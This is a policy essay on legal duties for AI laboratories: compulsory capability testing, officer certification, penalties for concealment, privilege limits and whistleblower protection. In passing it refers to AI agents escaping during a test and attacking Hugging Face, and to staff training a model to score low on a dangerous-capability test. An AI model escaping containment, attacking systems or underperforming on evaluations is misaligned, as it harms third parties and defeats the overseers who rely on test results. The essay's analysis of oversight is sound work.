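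The evidence for compulsory testing is stronger than for most of the other choices. Drug companies run the trials that the law demands, and Quality Egg tested its eggs only once before a rule required it to. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests three remedies for the risk that negligence law will discourage AI companies from investigating or documenting danger: requiring tests, counting records of such work as evidence of care, and making companies strictly liable for certain risks. Executives who sincerely believe their models are harmless don't expect to be held liable, and the paper adds that, under liability alone, the companies keenest to release models may be those that wrongly judge their models safest.

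A compulsory test can still be weak. An evaluator may miss a dangerous ability by prompting the model clumsily or giving up early, and the laboratory can then file a reassuring result. The law would have to specify which dangers to test for, which version of the model to test, which safeguards to switch off and how much effort to make, and a regulator would have to keep these requirements up to date.

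Outsiders should run some of the tests, and the laboratory should not be free to choose those outsiders. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, already has similar powers over online services. According to its *Online safety information gathering guidance*, Ofcom can order a service to perform a test and can have an independent expert report on the service. Ofcom can appoint the expert itself, or nominate or approve one for the company to appoint. The company pays, and its staff must help. Ofcom expects to use these reports only for serious or complex cases, but an AI regulator would need one for every major model.

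Companies may also do only what the list requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. One partial remedy is to give the outside testers some time to look for whatever they like.

### Certifying the record instead of the model

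An officer who certifies that a model is safe is making a prediction. A prosecutor could later use any doubt in the file to argue that she never believed it, so she has a reason to keep doubts out. She may also feel pressure to hide later evidence that contradicts her, as Joe Sullivan did at Uber.

It is safer to have the executive certify facts. She could state that the laboratory ran the listed tests on the version it is about to release, that nobody stopped a test early without explaining why, and that every adverse result went to the board and the regulator. She can honestly sign this even if the results are bad, but not if the laboratory has no results. The law should define "adverse" before testing begins, such as any score above a set threshold or any result an evaluator flags in writing. Otherwise she could later dismiss an alarming result as preliminary.

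Certification under Sarbanes-Oxley exposed many control weaknesses, but disclosing one may have put executives' jobs at greater risk. That risk might be smaller for AI executives, though nobody has tested this. Disclosing a material weakness makes a company stand out, but if every laboratory had to file its results for every model, an adverse result would be fairly ordinary.

An officer might also rely on signed assurances from her staff. She would have less excuse for this if outside testers sent their results directly to her and to the regulator. She should face no penalty for an honest mistake in a certificate if she corrects it promptly.

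### Personal penalties for hiding or falsifying results

The closest existing model for punishing concealment is the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*. When Ofcom formally demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure compliance. If the company then commits one of four offenses, the named manager is also guilty unless she took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The table lists the company's offenses from section 109 of the Act and the manager's maximum penalties from section 113.

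| What the company does | Company's state of mind | Manager's maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer as required | None needed | Fine |
| Gives information that is false in an important respect | Knowing or reckless | 2 years in prison |
| Encrypts information so that Ofcom can't understand it | Intent to prevent Ofcom from understanding it | 2 years in prison |
| Suppresses, destroys or alters information | Intent to keep it from Ofcom | 2 years in prison |

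The manager can be liable without having lied or known that anyone else did. Under section 110, she has a defense if she never knew that the company had named her. Ofcom normally asks for evidence that she has acknowledged being named, which makes that defense hard to use.

These offenses punish managers for how they handle information about a danger, not for the danger itself. A manager who hands over terrible results commits no offense, so the threat of prison gives her a reason to be candid with the regulator and no reason to avoid a test.

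A smaller penalty can deter concealment when discovery is more likely. Suppose that reporting a bad result would delay a launch and cost an officer a $500,000 bonus. If she has a 10 percent chance of being caught hiding the result, the penalty must be worse for her than losing $5 million to deter her. If an outside tester also has the result and the chance is 50 percent, the penalty only has to be worse than losing $1 million.

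The British version has some weaknesses that an AI law could avoid. A company that has never run a test can truthfully tell the regulator that it has no results, unless the regulator orders a test. Penalties for concealment therefore need compulsory tests alongside them. Once Ofcom has penalized a company for one of these offenses, nobody can prosecute the manager for failing to prevent it, so a regulator that takes the easier route of fining the company protects the manager. If the company didn't answer at all, Ofcom must first order it to comply and can prosecute the manager only if it still doesn't.

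Ofcom seems to prefer fines. *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* (Ofcom, 2024) lists penalties of £1.875 million for TikTok and £1.05 million for the provider of OnlyFans, both for supplying inaccurate information. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not answering a request, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks. Ofcom imposed all of these penalties on companies. An AI law should let the regulator fine the company and still prosecute the officer.

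British law may also be hard to enforce against a manager in California. By February 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 demands for information to businesses with US addresses, none of them through the treaty under which the two countries help each other in criminal cases (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). A US law would be easier to enforce against most of the leading laboratories.

### No discount for ignorance

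Slabe's proposal, published in August 2026, would deal with ignorance by not requiring prosecutors to show what anyone at the company knew. They would not need to attribute a guilty mind to the AI either. He borrows from a British offense under which a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under his version, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

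Slabe counts internal use as deployment. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests, could therefore fall under the offense if the harm was large enough.

A company that never tested its model, or tested it but kept no records, would struggle to prove that it took reasonable precautions. In the earlier numerical example, a lower penalty for an officer who didn't know of the danger was enough to remove her reason to test. Slabe's offense doesn't lower the penalty for not knowing. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, who said that thorough documentation can significantly reduce liability. This is professional opinion and not a study of verdicts, but British bank managers have reason to believe the same because of their duty to take reasonable steps.

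Slabe would apply the offense only to companies. He cites *Park* and *Dotterweich* only as precedents for separating the act from the fault. He knows that legislators can go further, because as a policy adviser in Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses that carry up to 25 years in prison for officers.

If his offense were extended to officers, a person could go to prison for failing to prove that she had been careful. The Online Safety Act instead requires prosecutors to prove that the manager failed to take all reasonable steps. If she produces enough evidence to raise one of the Act's specific defenses, they must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An AI law could similarly require the officer to produce evidence of her precautions, and then require prosecutors to show that they were inadequate. She would still need records, though just a few might be enough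 to create a reasonable doubt.

An executive on trial would also need access to the records that support her defense. The company owns them, and it might have dismissed her by then or claim privilege over the memo that clears her. The law would have to give her a right to use these records. It would also have to identify the responsible officer in advance, as the British banking rules do. Otherwise, a company could blame a safety chief who never had the power to stop a launch.

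Prosecutors and judges could quietly bring the discount back, much as US prosecutors have in drug cases. Sentencing rules could bar ignorance as mitigation for an officer who skipped a required test, but controlling whom prosecutors charge would be harder.

### Limited protection for prompt reports

A law can encourage reporting by granting immunity to the person who reports or by keeping the report secret from her opponents. Denmark gave air traffic controllers both protections. Environmental audits are a better guide to an executive's decisions than air traffic control is, and laws that kept audits secret seemed to reduce pollution, while laws that granted complete immunity seemed to increase it.

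An executive's report should be kept secret, but it should give her very little immunity. If she promptly tells the regulator about an adverse result, neither prosecutors nor plaintiffs should be able to use the report as an admission, and the regulator could waive the penalty for a late test that she reveals in it. But she should remain fully liable for what she does next. Otherwise, she could report a danger, release the model anyway, and avoid liability for the release.

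Secrecy should cover the report but not the test results it describes, so that an injured person can still obtain those results. The promise of secrecy also has to be broad enough to reassure the people who report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods examined two US laws, from 2015 and 2022, that encourage companies to tell the government about cyberattacks. These laws stop anyone from suing over the sharing itself, and companies keep any privilege they already had. But Schwarcz and colleagues point out that the laws don't stop plaintiffs in other lawsuits from demanding the same information.

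Ofcom has said that legal limits on what it can reveal about companies help encourage candid disclosures, according to the trade publication GRC Report. But a regulator has its own reasons to favor confidentiality.

Officers could abuse this protection by reporting trivial results to distract from a serious one, or by waiting until someone else is about to report. The deadline should run from when the officer knew or should have known of the result, and she should lose the protection if someone else has already told the regulator. This would give her a reason to report before her colleagues do, as in Denmark.

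### Limits on privilege

If lawyers can make a required test privileged by commissioning it, a company can satisfy the duty to test and still hide the result. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has this gap in its powers, because it cannot demand privileged material in an information notice and doesn't think a company's staff have to give such material to the independent expert. An AI law should state that required tests, their logs and their results are never privileged, whoever orders them. Lawyers' advice about what to do with the results could stay privileged.

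Schwarcz and colleagues reject two earlier proposals for a broad cybersecurity privilege that would have covered precautions as well as the response to an attack, because interviews with breach lawyers suggest that companies would still test their security if precautions were not privileged. They also warn that under a broad privilege, companies might bring consultants into ordinary computer operations just to make the records secret, and plaintiffs and regulators would lose evidence of careless security.

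They would instead create a privilege for a company's response to an incident. The privilege would not depend on hiring a lawyer, and it would cover candid messages among the company's technical staff. The company could also share an investigator's report with regulators and insurers without losing the protection. They also suggest barring plaintiffs from using improvements made after a breach as proof that the earlier security was poor. US courts already have a similar rule for repairs after accidents.

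Keeping the investigation secret would make it harder to hold companies to account, so Schwarcz and colleagues would pair secrecy with a duty to preserve or disclose the underlying evidence. In their most ambitious version, automatic tools would copy server logs and files after a serious breach, and plaintiffs could obtain the copies in a lawsuit. The company would have less control over what evidence survives because its lawyers could no longer narrow the investigation.

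A dangerous-capability evaluation normally happens before any harm, so under this proposal it would not be privileged. Testing could be harder to separate from response when an incident happens during a test, as in the July 2026 intrusions. A laboratory could argue that everything it recorded from the moment its agents escaped was part of its response. The law would have to treat the test's logs as evidence and only the later analysis as privileged response.

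Removing legal privilege from test reports may still encourage lawyers to tone down their wording. Automatic logs and a separate account by an outsider limit the damage, because readers can compare them with the laboratory's version.

### Protected channels for staff

Regulators and outside testers will miss things that employees know. According to a figure cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Employees may also be the only check on an officer who insists on hearing bad news by telephone rather than in writing.

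California bars employers from punishing staff who report a violation of law, either to the government or within the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, describes the main gap. If a company released a model that tests showed could give an attacker very effective help with bioweapons, an employee who warned the government would have had no protection under that statute unless the release broke a law. SB 53 now protects some reports of catastrophic risk that involve no violation, and a proposed federal bill would protect more, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. If tests were compulsory, skipping one or hiding its result would be a violation, so the older California statute would protect employees who reported it.

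An employee who discloses information to a private evaluator is sharing it outside both the company and the government. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organizations and that they "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers. LawAI is cautious about broad protection because a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one employee, and because publishing details of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it.

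I agree with Bullock about disclosures to any group an employee chooses, but disclosures to an evaluator whom the law requires a laboratory to admit are different. If an engineer can't safely tell her that the laboratory gave her a weakened model, her report will mislead the regulator. The law could protect confidential disclosures to an approved evaluator about the test she is running, and require her to keep the laboratory's secrets. Ganz and Koch propose a related protection for evaluators and their employees who report a danger to the authorities. They advise against protecting disclosures to the public in US law, because there is no precedent for it.

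They would also protect "duty speech," or warnings given as part of someone's job. Otherwise an employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a bad result was just doing her job, not blowing the whistle. This could matter more at an AI laboratory than almost anywhere else, because its evaluators are paid to find bad results.

Contracts can silence people whom a statute protects. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign sweeping nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Ganz and Koch would invalidate any contract term that blocks a protected disclosure. They would also presume that a dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation, and impose criminal penalties on the managers responsible. Like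 the British information offenses, a penalty for retaliation gives an officer no reason to avoid a test, though it may make managers nervous about dismissing a poor employee who has recently filed a report.

### One bad result, from test to release

Suppose a laboratory has trained a new model and named its research chief as the officer responsible for weapons evaluations. The law requires a test with the safeguards switched off, and the result counts as adverse if the model outscores most human experts. An approved outside group runs its own version of the test.

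On Monday the model crosses that line in the laboratory's test. The testing software copies the result and the logs to an archive that staff can't edit. The officer has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and on Wednesday she reports that the result is uncertain and that testing continues. If she said nothing, the outside group's report would probably expose her.

She delays the launch, and her staff add safeguards. In the next round, the outside testers still get useful help from the model in two of 200 attempts. She decides to release it, but first she must sign a certificate that lists every test, including Monday's, and states that the regulator and the board have seen both adverse results. She does not certify that the model is safe. One engineer thinks the release is a mistake, so the certificate also includes his written objection.

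| Record | Can the regulator see it? | Can an injured person obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and logs | Yes | Yes, with court limits on who reads the weapons details |
| The officer's report on Wednesday | Yes | No |
| The certificate and the engineer's objection | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer's advice on whether to release | No | No |
| An investigation after any later incident | Yes | No, but she can obtain the preserved evidence behind it |

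If someone later uses the model to make a weapon, the officer can point to the delay, the safeguards and the second round of tests. A jury might still decide that two successes in 200 were too many, and her candid record could help convict her. Lawmakers can't rule that out without also excusing careless releases.

She could have avoided some of this by acting before Monday. Staff can try the model informally, learn that it will score too high, and train it to do badly on that test. They can also submit an earlier, weaker version, or discuss their worst fears only in person. Automatic logs would record the informal attempts, but someone would have to find them among an enormous number of ordinary queries. Outside testers who hope for more work may also be lenient with a laboratory unless the regulator assigns them. The duty to test should begin with internal use, because if it began only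 at public release, the company could use a dangerous model internally for months.

### The case for liability on the firm alone

Many people who want stricter AI liability would not impose it on executives. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill that would hold only the developer liable. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make a developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage.

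Strict liability for the firm would make candor less risky, because victims would not have to prove carelessness and a frightening memo would add less to their case. The memo would still help them prove that the model caused the harm, or persuade a court to add punitive damages. But the firm would have to pay whether or not it had tested, so it would have a reason to test and avoid the harm. As Pfaff and Sanchirico showed, that reasoning holds only if investigators are about as likely to trace the harm to a firm that didn't test as to one that did. That is probably true after a catastrophe, and less likely after a small pollution leak.

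Exempting executives from personal liability also keeps their interests from conflicting with the company's when it decides whether to report a danger. Fines on firms are small mainly because legislators have kept them small. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. A laboratory with $500 million in revenue could be fined $50 million under that rule, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the state AI laws.

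But regulators have to collect the fines they impose. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines, worth more than £7 million in total, on 11 providers, and that only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He said that most of the companies were small and based overseas, and that he expected larger firms to be more likely to pay. His figures are therefore better evidence about firms beyond a regulator's reach than about OpenAI or Google.

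The larger problem is that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that liability therefore gives a firm no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount. A laboratory that might cause a pandemic is in that position. There is also reason to doubt liability aimed at the firm because Meta, General Motors and the tobacco companies controlled or softened internal evidence when the main legal threat was to the firm. But plaintiffs in those cases often had to prove what the company knew, so the cases don't show how a firm would behave under strict liability.

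I would make the firm liable for the harm itself, and reserve personal penalties for skipping a required test, signing a false certificate, hiding a result or punishing someone who reports one. An officer can avoid all of these penalties by testing and telling the truth, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Of this package, I would first drop the extension of Slabe's offense to officers. It adds some pressure to take precautions, but it is also the part most likely to make an honest officer regret what she wrote down.
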